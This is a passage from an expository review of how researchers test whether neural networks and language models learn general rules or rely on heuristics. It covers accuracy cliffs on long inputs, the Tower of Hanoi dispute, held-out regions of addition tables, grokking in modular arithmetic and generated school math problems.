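accuracy = exp(−b × n × a^(n−1))

When a = 1, this equals (1 − e)^n, with b = −ln(1 − e). When a is above 1, the error rate per step rises with the length of the task. For a = 1.01, the rate is about 2.7 times as high in a 100-step task as in a one-step task.

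The smooth curve fitted worse on all 19 combinations of model and task, by at least 35 points on the adjusted AIC and by as many as 1,600. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain this. If some problems had higher error rates than others, they would fail first and the rest would decline more slowly, so the curve would flatten out instead of steepening. Three other formulas for a cliff fitted about as well as the one above, so the data do not show which is right. But all four put the 50% point at nearly the same length:

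| Model | Addition: digits at 50% accuracy | Letter replacement, 13-letter alphabet: letters at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Not tested | 167 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 244 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 73 | 55 |

If a model's accuracy at addition drops sharply beyond a certain length, it may have heuristics only for shorter numbers. This explanation is less convincing for replacing letters, because each letter is independent of the others and the whole rule is a table with 13 entries. Gemini 2.5 Pro could add numbers with more than 300 digits, which requires carrying, so it probably had a procedure for replacing 21 letters. More plausibly, models lose their place in long strings or misread letters that share a token. Either problem would make errors more common in longer strings even if the model had the rule.

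Hou and colleagues describe the pattern with a model from statistical physics in which errors at different positions influence each other, but they say the mechanism is unknown. They rule out context length as the cause, because the cliffs occurred at lengths of 7 to 344 and the language models can read around 100,000 tokens. Putting ten problems in each prompt may still have mattered. At 244 digits, one reply has to contain about 2,440 digits of answers, and a language model might do better on one sum at a time.

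Given these results, a tester can't assume that a noisy rule-follower has a constant error rate per step. If accuracy falls faster than a constant rate predicts, that favors heuristics only if the tester has a reason to think the error rate would not rise with length. When the training lengths are known, the length at which accuracy drops sharply is more useful evidence, because a noisy rule-follower would not be expected to start failing exactly one digit beyond the longest training length.

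### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A test of long inputs is often also a test of long outputs. This was a central issue in a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study in which Apple researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. In one of these puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the moves.

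Accuracy fell to zero on large versions of every puzzle. Models that write out long reasoning solved larger puzzles than ordinary versions of the same models before also failing. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), performance on the Tower of Hanoi deteriorated sharply beyond about eight disks. That sounds like a cliff, but each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A noisy rule-follower with a constant error rate of 0.5% per move would produce these scores:

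| Disks | Moves | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

This is the same smooth curve as before, plotted against the number of disks instead of the number of moves. Shojaee and colleagues ran 25 attempts at each size, so a model that scored zero could still have a true accuracy of up to about 11%. To tell whether a model follows a rule, a tester would need to plot accuracy against the number of moves and record where the first wrong move occurs.

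*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the number of moves measures how much a model has to write but is a poor measure of how hard the problem is, because each correct move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to determine. It reports a preliminary test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 were asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, far above the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed.

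The output limit would make the largest puzzles impossible, but it can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full list of moves needs about 2,550 tokens. The reasoning also counts toward the limit, but Shojaee and colleagues found that models used fewer tokens once the puzzles became too hard for them, and stayed well below the limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* mentions one explanation, that models reduce their effort when they cannot complete the solution.

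The program is also weaker evidence of a rule than it seems. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could reproduce the program from memory. Reciting a rule doesn't show that the model can carry it out. Giving the model an explicit algorithm didn't help either, which suggests that it lacked more than the rule.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also reports that some of the puzzles had no solution. Testers can't learn anything about a model from a score of zero on these. They should first run a conventional program on every item to confirm that it has an answer and count how many tokens the answer needs.

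### Moving the cliff without changing the rule

If a sharp drop in accuracy on longer inputs disappears without new training examples of the task, the model didn't need such examples to handle those inputs. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to add numbers written in reverse. Models that saw only additions of up to 16 digits did poorly on longer ones. When the researchers also trained them on related tasks with up to 32 digits, such as adding each column without carrying and marking where carries occur, the best models could add numbers approaching 32 digits. Training them to copy the first of two long numbers did not help, so seeing long inputs was not enough.

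The two extra tasks contain everything needed for addition, so they may have taught the models the rule instead of helping them apply it to more digits. But training on longer subtractions also worked. As with the BERT models on HANS, results varied considerably between copies that differed only in their random starting values. Cai and colleagues also taught reverse addition to SmolLM-360M, a small language model, at different points in its ordinary training on text. The later they taught it, the longer the numbers it could handle, although it could not do the task at all before this extra training.

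*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that networks with a fixed amount of memory must fail on long enough inputs. Such networks include the LSTM that Zaremba and Sutskever used and newer designs called state space models. After the network reads a sum, its memory is in one of a finite number of states, and that state determines how likely each answer is. As sums get longer, the number of possible answers eventually exceeds the number of states, so two sums with different answers must lead to the same state, and the network can't reliably answer both correctly. Writing out reasoning does not help, because the memory stays the same size.

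A network with a memory of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each has about 10^4,816 possible states, so the proof doesn't rule out its adding numbers with thousands of digits. The proof therefore doesn't explain why a real network fails at 20 digits. It also doesn't apply to standard transformers, whose memory grows with the text.

Malach and colleagues then gave a state space model called Mamba an external memory that it could read and write one step at a time. They trained it on worked examples of adding numbers with up to five digits, and it then added 1,000-digit numbers. With the memory tool, every step looks the same however long the numbers are. The gains on the Tower of Hanoi were smaller. The network and the tool produced these results together, and the training examples showed the network each step of the procedure.

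The network in Wei (2026), *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, applies one small learned rule at every position, repeating until the result stops changing. After training on 16-digit sums, it reportedly added million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. Wei argues that any accuracy below 100% proves that a model has not learned a rule, but this standard excludes models that follow a rule and sometimes make errors. The result is better evidence that treating all digit columns alike prevents the sharp drop in accuracy on longer sums than it is for Wei's standard.

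Written reasoning can raise or lower the input length at which a model's accuracy drops sharply. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained models to judge whether statements in logic were true, then tested them on statements that needed longer proofs than those in training. Some models wrote a proof first and others answered directly. Writing proofs helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. On a narrow set of statements with very long proofs, direct answers were up to 50 points more accurate for a model with seven billion parameters. The models that wrote proofs made fewer wrong judgments but often failed to finish, so a tester should count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones. The direct answers were only "true" or "false", so their higher score could come from a shortcut.

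Testers who can't retrain a model can still try splitting the task to raise the length at which accuracy drops sharply. Hou and colleagues had models solve the strings of quantum symbols in separate parts and then combine the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length at which accuracy fell to 50% rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The rule for each position was the same throughout, so the model could already apply it beyond 80 positions when each part was short. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much less when its answers also had to include the correct overall factor, because it made errors when combining the parts. An improvement from splitting can therefore show that a model had a usable procedure, but if accuracy doesn't improve, the tester has to check the combining step before drawing any conclusion.

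## Holding out whole regions of a task

A model that has the rule for addition can still fail on sums longer than those in its training data. Testers who control that data can avoid this problem by choosing test sums that are far from all the training sums but not longer than them. They can do this by training a model from scratch or by training a finished model further on new examples (*fine-tuning*).

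The usual method is a random split. For addition, the tester might train the model on a random 70% of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and test it on the rest. The model can't have memorized the answers to the tested sums, but it can still interpolate between neighboring ones. The sum 50 + 50 has eight neighbors in which each number differs by at most one, and the chance that all eight are missing from training is 0.3^8, or about 1 in 15,000. A model that has learned 50 + 49 = 99 and 50 + 51 = 101 can arrive at 100 without a procedure for adding.

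A *held-out region* is a connected block of a task's inputs that the tester removes from training and uses for testing. An input in the middle of a large block may be ten or more steps from the nearest training example. A model that interpolates should do well near the edges and fail in the middle, whereas a model that learned a rule from the remaining data should do equally well throughout.

### The missing square

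Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, arranged the 10,000 pairs in a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. They removed the square of 441 pairs in which both numbers are from 40 to 60, and trained the models on the remaining 96%. Every number from 40 to 60 still appeared in other training sums, so the test contained no unfamiliar tokens.

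They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2-medium separately on five tasks:

- ordinary addition
- addition in base 9
- addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113
- calculating a + 2b + 3 from a and b
- working out how many chickens and rabbits are on a farm from the number of heads and legs

With a random split, the models scored 100% on every task. With the square removed, they answered correctly near its edges but failed in the middle. Hu and colleagues call these failures "holes". Holes also appeared when they removed squares elsewhere, when they trained GPT-2 from scratch on base-9 addition, and when they repeated some training sums so that all numbers occurred about equally often. They concluded that the models used "case-based reasoning", meaning that the models relied on similar training examples.

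### What closed the hole and what did not

Hu and colleagues then varied the training data, the model and the form of the answers:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Numbers up to 499, with a square 100 wide | The hole remained |
| Llama-2-7B, trained from scratch on base-9 addition | 30.2% in the square, against 92% with a random split |
| Llama-2-7B, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on base-9 addition | No obvious hole |
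| The same pretrained model, with letters in place of digits | A hole appeared |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on base-9 addition, with a square 300 wide | 97.5% in the square, against 99.98% with a random split |
| GPT-2, trained to write out the column steps | Much better in squares at least 20 wide, but with triangular holes |

The first result is weak evidence that more data doesn't help, because the held-out square grew along with the range of numbers. Its center was about 50 steps from the nearest training example, up from 11.

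GPT-3.5's score is hard to explain by interpolation between close neighbors, since the middle of its held-out square was 150 steps away from any training example. Hu and colleagues still count the result as a hole because the errors clustered in one area, and they suggest that stronger models can use more distant cases. The clustering is evidence against the view that the model follows a rule and makes random errors. But if a model can use cases at any distance, the case-based explanation predicts almost nothing about the score. Base-9 sums may also have appeared in GPT-3.5's original training data.

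The test with letters addresses that worry. Hu and colleagues wrote the base-9 sum 1 + 8 = 10 as B + I = BA, a notation Llama-2 had probably never seen. The model learned the training sums almost perfectly but failed on those in the held-out square. So it had not learned a rule that works for any symbols, though it could have had one that works only for ordinary digits.

The triangular holes are the most informative result. When GPT-2 wrote out its steps, it solved 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which requires adding 4, 4 and a carried 1 in the tens column. GPT-2 had never seen that step, because every pair of numbers in the forties was inside the held-out square. It had seen 4 + 4 without a carry in the units column of other sums. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model reproduced steps it had seen and couldn't generalize them.

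But column addition also relies on a memorized table of one-digit sums. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the entries "unit rules" and saying that a training set has to cover them for a test to be fair, but their square removed some of them. A model that had mastered the column procedure but had a gap in its table would have failed on the same sums. The triangles therefore show that GPT-2 couldn't work out 4 + 4 + 1 from 4 + 4, but not that it lacked the column procedure.

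A missing step may also explain errors by the version of Llama-2 trained from scratch on larger base-9 numbers. It answered 500 instead of 800 for 400 + 400, and 501 instead of 801 for 400 + 401. Most of its errors came when both numbers began with 4, and the held-out square contained every such pair. The last two digits were right, so the model seems to have learned each column separately. This is evidence against one rule for all columns, but the model could have made these errors without comparing whole sums with their neighbors.

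As a remedy, Hu and colleagues put a short program for column addition in the prompt and fine-tuned models to quote each line as they carried it out. They trained on numbers of up to five digits. Llama-2-7B then scored 91.1% on nine-digit sums, compared with less than 40% after training on ordinary written steps. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to score above 95% on 12-digit sums. The models always chose the right line of the program, and their remaining errors were slips in carrying it out, such as removing two digits from the end of a number instead of one. These are the errors to expect from a model that follows a rule imperfectly. Hu and colleagues tested these models on longer numbers but not on the missing square, so it is unknown whether the method fixes the failures there.

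### What a hole leaves open

Whether a hole appears also depends on the network's design. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) built a transformer that uses sine and cosine functions to compute how tokens relate to one another. They fine-tuned it and an ordinary transformer, OLMo-1B, on addition modulo 113 and on a + 2b + 3. Both learned the training examples almost perfectly. OLMo-1B scored near zero in the middle of the missing square, while FANformer had no obvious hole.

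Dong and colleagues conclude that FANformer has a stronger tendency to learn rules, but it may just be well suited to these tasks. Its sine and cosine functions repeat at regular intervals, as do remainders after division by 113 and the last digits of numbers. A network that easily learns the right pattern can extend it across a gap from fewer examples. Testing a + 2b + 3 on numbers above 99 would show how far the pattern extends.

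Hu and colleagues also trained five networks on addition modulo 59 with a square of the addition table removed, and holes appeared again. They used a setup in which other researchers had seen networks shift suddenly from stored answers to a rule. Those researchers had looked inside the networks and found that they represented each number as an angle, like a position on a clock face, and added the angles.

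This result doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because removing the square means training a different network. A network trained on a random 80% of the pairs may add angles correctly, while one trained without the square may never learn a set of angles that works everywhere. A network may need nearby examples to form good representations of the numbers, but still compute by a rule once it has those representations. Holding out a region therefore gives evidence about what a network learns from incomplete data, and a tester needs other evidence to draw conclusions about a network trained on complete data.

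### Removing one digit

The distinction between representing a number and adding it matters even more when a tester removes a number from the training problems. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained networks on 10,000 problems that add and subtract two to four single digits, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. They left out every problem in which zero was one of the numbers or the whole answer, but the symbol 0 still appeared at the end of answers such as 10.

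None of the networks could solve problems with zero, whether or not they had first been trained on English text. The researchers also gave two open models with about a billion parameters new symbols for the digits, and those models failed too. But when 64 of the 10,000 training problems contained zero, a GPT-2-sized network first trained on English text scored above 60%, and with 1,024 it scored above 90%. Training on English text first roughly halved the number of examples the network needed, even though Zeng and colleagues had removed numerals and mathematical symbols from that text.

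They then removed each of the other digits in turn. The hardest were 0 and 9, followed by 1, and the easiest were 4 to 6. In base 8, the hardest were 0 and 7. One explanation is that carrying begins at 9 in base 10 and at 7 in base 8. Another is that the network interpolates, which is easier for middle digits because they have neighbors on both sides. The base 8 result can't separate the two explanations, because the highest digit in any base is also the one that carries when 1 is added. The network's internal representations offer some support for interpolation. When the missing digit was in the middle, its representation was similar to those of more other digits than when it was 0 or 9.

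Zeng and colleagues also checked whether wrong answers would have been right with another digit in place of the missing one. For one trained network per digit, they found:

| Missing digit | Most common replacements, with share of errors explained |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (41%), 5 (35%) |
| 1 | 3 (59%), 2 (22%) |
| 5 | 6 (80%), 4 (9%) |
| 7 | 6 (89%) |
| 8 | 7 (88%), 6 (6%) |
| 9 | 6 (53%), 5 (37%) |

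A network that treats 7 as 6 and then gets the right answer for 6 has added correctly but misunderstood the symbol 7, which it had little chance to learn except from answers such as 17. A rule for adding could not have supplied the symbol's meaning. Low scores on a missing digit are therefore weak evidence against a rule, and the wrong answers are more useful than the scores.

### New combinations of familiar words

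A tester can also keep every symbol in the training data and remove only some combinations. People who understand "John saw Mary" also understand "Mary saw John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property *systematicity* in 1988 and argued that neural networks did not explain it. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in *Nature* that they had met this challenge with a training method called meta-learning for compositionality.

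Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages. In each one, four words stand for colored discs and three stand for instructions, such as "repeat the disc before this word three times". The network reads some examples and a new phrase, then outputs the discs the phrase describes. One color word appears in the examples only by itself, and the new phrase combines it with the instructions. They described their best version as "perfectly systematic".

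Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, retested that version with the original languages and examples, changing only the phrase. Of 100 random phrases, the network got 51 right for every assignment of words to colors, 24 for some assignments and 25 for none. On one phrase, it was right 62% of the time when the new color was green and 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples raised these scores to 73% and 41%. A rule that treats words as arbitrary labels would be equally accurate for every color and every order.

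Goodale and Mascarenhas then varied the number in the instruction to repeat a disc three times. The network could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, though less accurately for higher numbers. It could not learn to repeat it once or nine times, even when the examples included the answer and it only had to copy it. Its training had included only instructions that produced two to eight discs. When they trained a new version without instructions that produced four discs, it could not reliably repeat a disc four times, although it had seen instructions that produced three and five.

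*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) had already reported that the network failed on several examples. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) interprets the network's limits more favorably. The network learns to handle new combinations within the kind of task it trained on, and people may also have acquired this ability through practice. That would explain the failure at nine repetitions, but not why the network failed on phrases from the same kind of language it had trained on, with familiar words and instructions.

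Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would do better on the new phrases, but they didn't test any people. They also argue that perfect scores would not have been enough, because Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why systematic minds are systematic. If a language had only four sentences, a list of all four would be enough to produce perfect behavior, but it wouldn't explain why that behavior is systematic.

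### Choosing the region

Accuracy over the whole region can hide a hole. GPT-2 scored 100% on a square 10 wide, whose middle is six steps from the nearest training example. A model that could reach exactly six steps into any square would still score 82% on the square 20 wide, because 360 of its 441 pairs lie that close to an edge. Testers should plot accuracy against the distance to the nearest training example. They also have several choices to make:

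| Choice | Problem | Safer design |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A small region tests only close neighbors | Try several sizes and keep the training set large enough for 100% on a random split |
| Place | One location may be unusually easy or hard | Use several random locations and list the steps that occur only inside each |
| Shape | A full row and column remove a number completely, and a diagonal band can remove every sum with a particular answer | Use a square to test interpolation, and a row and column to test whether the model can infer what a symbol means |
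| Seeds | Trained copies of one network can behave differently, as BERT's did on HANS | Train at least five copies and report each one |

The effects of size and missing steps are easy to confuse because holding out a larger square can also remove a step of the calculation from the training data. On the grid of two-digit numbers, any square 20 wide contains all pairs for at least one combination of tens digits, so holding it out removes a step such as 4 + 4 + 1, where the 1 is carried. A square 10 wide, from 45 to 55, removes no such step. Testers can separate the two effects by using numbers up to 999. Holding out the pairs from 440 to 460 leaves the step in the training data, for example in 147 + 248.

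Researchers can also run simple interpolation methods on the same data for comparison. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes problems built from pairs drawn from seven logical operations, such as AND and XOR. The researchers removed one of the 49 pairs at a time from the training data. A method that copies the nearest training example scored 0% on the missing pairs, and the best simple method scored at most 18.2%. The transformer beat them on every pair, so these kinds of interpolation can't account for its results.

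Holding out scattered combinations is a weaker test than holding out whole regions. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) trained transformers to find a given digit of a number in bases from 2 to 30. They scored 99.83% on combinations of number and base that were missing from the training data. They could not have memorized the answers to those combinations, but the paper notes that this doesn't prove unlimited generalization.

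Testers who can't train a model can remove examples from the prompt instead. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten worked examples before each of 14 base-9 sums. Five were random, and five differed from the tested sum in only one digit. When they removed examples in different combinations, the similar ones mattered more for all 14 sums. But similar examples also share most of their column steps with the tested sum, so they would help a model that knows the procedure but lacks the base-9 table. A better test would compare examples that are close to the tested sum in size but have different column steps with examples that share its column steps but are far from it in size.

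## Training from scratch on known data

Researchers who train a network from scratch choose all its training data, so they know which examples it contains and how often each appears. Testers who fine-tune an existing model can't be sure what it had already learned, as with GPT-3.5 and base-9 sums. If a program generated the training examples, the researchers also know the rule behind them. They can leave a whole class of problems out of the data, so the network can't have stored the answers to them.

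Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that existing school math problems don't offer this control. The web contains an unknown number of problems like those in GSM8K, possibly the same ones with different numbers. GSM8K's training set has only about 7,500 problems, too few to train a model from scratch, and extra problems written by GPT-4 may reuse a few solution patterns.

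These networks are usually small and trained only on the task, so their behavior may be a poor guide to that of commercial language models. Researchers have begun to address this by mixing generated problems into ordinary web text for training.

### A network that learns the rule late

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 113, one of the tasks that Hu and colleagues used. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The main network trained on a random 30% of them for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training examples). It soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

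The final score doesn't rule out interpolation, because about 94% of the unseen pairs have at least one immediate neighbor in the training data. Nanda and colleagues settled the question by working out what the network computed.

The model adds the numbers as angles on a clock face. For addition modulo 7, the clock has seven positions, 51.4 degrees apart, and 5 + 4 = 9 wraps around to 2.

1. The network turns each number into an angle and stores its cosine and sine. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The number 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434.

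2. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B ≈ −0.222

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B ≈ 0.975

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is position 2.

3. It gives each possible answer c, at angle C, the score cos(A + B − C), which is highest when the two angles match:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
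|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

On a clock with 113 positions, neighbors are only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next one 0.998. The network separates the two more clearly by using five clocks at once. Going from one number to the next moves the hand 14 positions on one clock and 35, 41, 42 and 52 on the others. If all five clocks counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and an answer off by one would score about −2.

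Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's output scores. Deleting any of the five frequencies made its answers much worse, while deleting everything else made them slightly better. Replacing the scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines also made the answers slightly better.

The clock procedure is a general rule for this task because it handles all 12,769 pairs in the same way. Like column addition, it relies on a memorized table, which here contains the angles of the 113 numbers. But the task has no carrying and no numbers above 112, so the result doesn't show that a language model adds 47 and 38 this way.

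### Measures that change before accuracy does

Knowing the mechanism allowed Nanda and colleagues to look back at how it had developed. They used the network's *loss*, the penalty that training tries to reduce, which is −ln(p) if the network gives the right answer probability p. They calculated two variants at each stage of training:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when the output scores keep only the five clock frequencies. It falls as the rule starts to work.
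- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the output scores lose those five frequencies. It rises as the network stops relying on stored answers.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

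The network's answers change little during the long middle phase. It gets the training pairs right and does badly on the others, as a table of stored answers would. But the rise in excluded loss shows that it increasingly uses the clock procedure for the training pairs. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the stored answers interferes with the general procedure until cleanup.

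The cleanup depends on weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the network's adjustable numbers. The clock procedure works with smaller numbers than storing answers requires, so the stored answers gradually disappear. The networks never generalized without weight decay or something similar. When they had enough training data, they generalized without a delay.

A network can therefore fail on new items even after learning most of a rule, and a black-box test can't detect this. The two measures don't help with an unfamiliar network either, because calculating them requires knowing the finished mechanism. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to small networks on one task and that they can't predict when a jump will happen. Even within modular arithmetic, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*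 (2024) found that which measure best tracks learning depends on the operation.

Behavior also can't show which rule a network has learned. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which changing the training settings changed the mechanism that networks learned for modular addition.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that networks multiply modulo a prime number by turning multiplication into addition. Multiplication had long seemed to need a messier method than addition, because networks appeared to use every clock frequency at once, but the paper argues that researchers had been looking for the wrong kind of pattern. The conversion to addition works by writing each number as a power. Modulo 7, for example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁹. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. Multiplying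 directly gives 20, which is also 6 modulo 7. A network can therefore multiply by adding exponents on a clock with six positions.

### School problems from a generator

Ye and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model trained only on school mathematics learns to reason or just memorizes solution patterns. They wrote a program that generates problems resembling those in GSM8K:

1. It picks one of four hierarchies, such as schools, classrooms, backpacks and stationery, and selects a few items from each level.
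2. It creates up to 20 quantities (28 in a harder set) and makes each one depend on up to four others or on a random number.
3. It describes each quantity in a sentence, shuffles the sentences and adds a question.
4. It writes out a solution one operation at a time, including only the quantities that the question requires. All arithmetic is modulo 23, to keep the numbers small.

In one easy problem, the model must find how many backpacks Central High has. The school has 17 + 13 = 30 film studios, or 7 modulo 23. Each studio has 9 daypacks and 13 messenger bags, which makes 22 backpacks, so the answer is 7 × 22 = 154, or 16 modulo 23. The model has to learn from many problems that daypacks and messenger bags are both backpacks, because this fact is not in the problem.

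To count the solution patterns, Ye and colleagues reduced each solution to a template of its steps, ignoring the numbers, names and letters. They estimated at least 7 billion templates for solutions with 15 operations, and at least 90 trillion for those with 21 operations in the harder set. Their main network, about the size of GPT-2 small, has around 100 million parameters, so the harder set has nearly a million templates per parameter. They also divided the templates between training and testing, so no test problem shared a template with a training problem.

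This rules out looking up whole solutions, but the network could still look up individual steps, since a table of sums modulo 23 has only 529 entries and would be easy to store. The test is whether the network has a general rule for choosing the steps, which requires finding the quantities that the answer depends on and calculating them in a workable order.

The main network, with 12 layers, did well on problems longer than any in its training data. The last column gives the implied error rate, assuming independent errors:

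| Longest training solutions | Operations in test | Accuracy | Implied error per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 operations | 15 | 99.3% | 0.05% |
| 15 operations | 20 | 92.0% | 0.4% |
| 15 operations | 23 | 77.9% | 1.1% |
| 21 operations | 21 | 99.5% | 0.02% |
| 21 operations | 28 | 96.0% | 0.15% |
| 21 operations | 32 | 84.3% | 0.5% |

The network still solved 77.9% of problems with eight more operations than it had seen, so the scores don't show the sharp drop expected of narrow heuristics. But the implied error rate rose about twentyfold in both sets, which doesn't fit a rule with a constant error rate either.

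Longer chains of reasoning may explain the rise. Before the network writes its first step, it has to identify every quantity it will need, and Ye and colleagues found that deeper layers were better at identifying quantities further removed from the question. On problems with 32 operations, a 4-layer network scored 27.3%, while a 20-layer network with about half as many parameters scored 87.4%. This looks more like a network that has learned a general rule but lacks the depth to carry it out than one that lacks heuristics for long problems.

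The networks almost never included an unnecessary step in their solutions, which also suggests planning, since a solver without a plan could calculate every available quantity until it reached the answer. Ye and colleagues confirmed this with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal state. The probes could usually identify the necessary quantities before the network wrote any of the solution.

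When Ye and colleagues kept a problem but changed its question, the networks sometimes calculated unnecessary quantities. In more than half of these cases, the probes showed that the network had marked the quantity as necessary from the start, so the mistakes were often systematic rather than random. Repeatable errors don't by themselves show that a model uses heuristics, because a planning procedure can also go wrong consistently.

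### The same problems in a web-text model

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 on 210 billion tokens, mostly web text, with 0.09% of the data replaced by 500,000 generated problems of this kind, each needing at most 10 operations. They compared it with a model that started from the same parameter values and trained on the same text, apart from the experimental changes. Both models saw three solved examples before each question. Random guessing among the 23 possible answers would be right 4.3% of the time.

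| Operations | With the problems in training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 39.2% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 51.5% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 19.1% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 11 | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| 12 | 6.4% | 2.6% |

The added problems clearly helped, but mostly on short solutions. Bordt and Pawelczyk report that their model had a small but statistically significant ability to solve problems longer than those in training, and they describe its behavior as similar to that of the networks trained by Ye and colleagues. But its accuracy was much lower. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model scored 7.2% on problems one operation longer than its training limit, while Ye's network scored 92.0% on problems five operations longer than its own limit. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model had barely learned the longest problems in its training range, so it had little ability to solve longer ones.

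Bordt and Pawelczyk also show one correct solution with 11 operations and no unnecessary steps, as evidence that the model didn't use shortcuts. The model solved about 580 of the roughly 8,000 problems they tested at that length, when guessing would have solved about 350. One good solution doesn't show how many of the other correct answers came from sound reasoning. A tester can find out by checking every step with a program, as Ye and colleagues did.

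They ran nine other experiments in the same training run, which could have affected the results. To check, they took a partly trained model and trained it briefly on the data from one experiment at a time, and found no sign that any experiment affected the others.

Model size also affected performance. The smaller OLMo model, with 179 million parameters, did badly on even the simplest problems. A network of around 100 million parameters that Ye and colleagues trained only on such problems had solved them almost perfectly, so the OLMo model probably failed for some reason other than being too small to represent the procedure.

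### Task frequency and model size

Competition from other text is a likely reason. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, first studied this in a simple mathematical model of a network that learns several tasks. In this model, each task consists of features, and the value of learning a feature is:

value = how often the task occurs × how much the feature matters to the task

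The network keeps the features with the highest values until it runs out of room. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. Multiplying importance by frequency gives the common task's first five features values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's first feature a value of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only features of the common task, and one with room for five also learns the first feature of the rare task.

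Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on web text mixed with examples of one of two artificial tasks. Each example consisted of two tokens and an answer. In one task, the models learned an order for 100 randomly chosen tokens and compared two of them. In the other, they added two of the tokens modulo 100. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs were held out for testing. The examples appeared at rates from one in every ten batches to roughly 1,000 per batch. At the lowest rate, a full run of about 50,000 batches contained around 5,000 examples, so the model saw each training pair about once.

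Larger models learned the tasks from much rarer examples and did well on the unseen pairs, so they had not just memorized more. On modular addition, only larger models given frequent examples showed grokking. Huang and colleagues found clock frequencies inside these models like those in the tiny networks.

They also varied the spacing of examples while keeping the total the same, for instance by adding 10 examples every 10 batches or 100 every 100 batches. Wider gaps made learning worse, and small models lost more of what they had learned between groups of examples. In the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text often pushed the neurons used for the comparison task in directions that interfered with it. This interference was close to zero in the 1-billion-parameter model.

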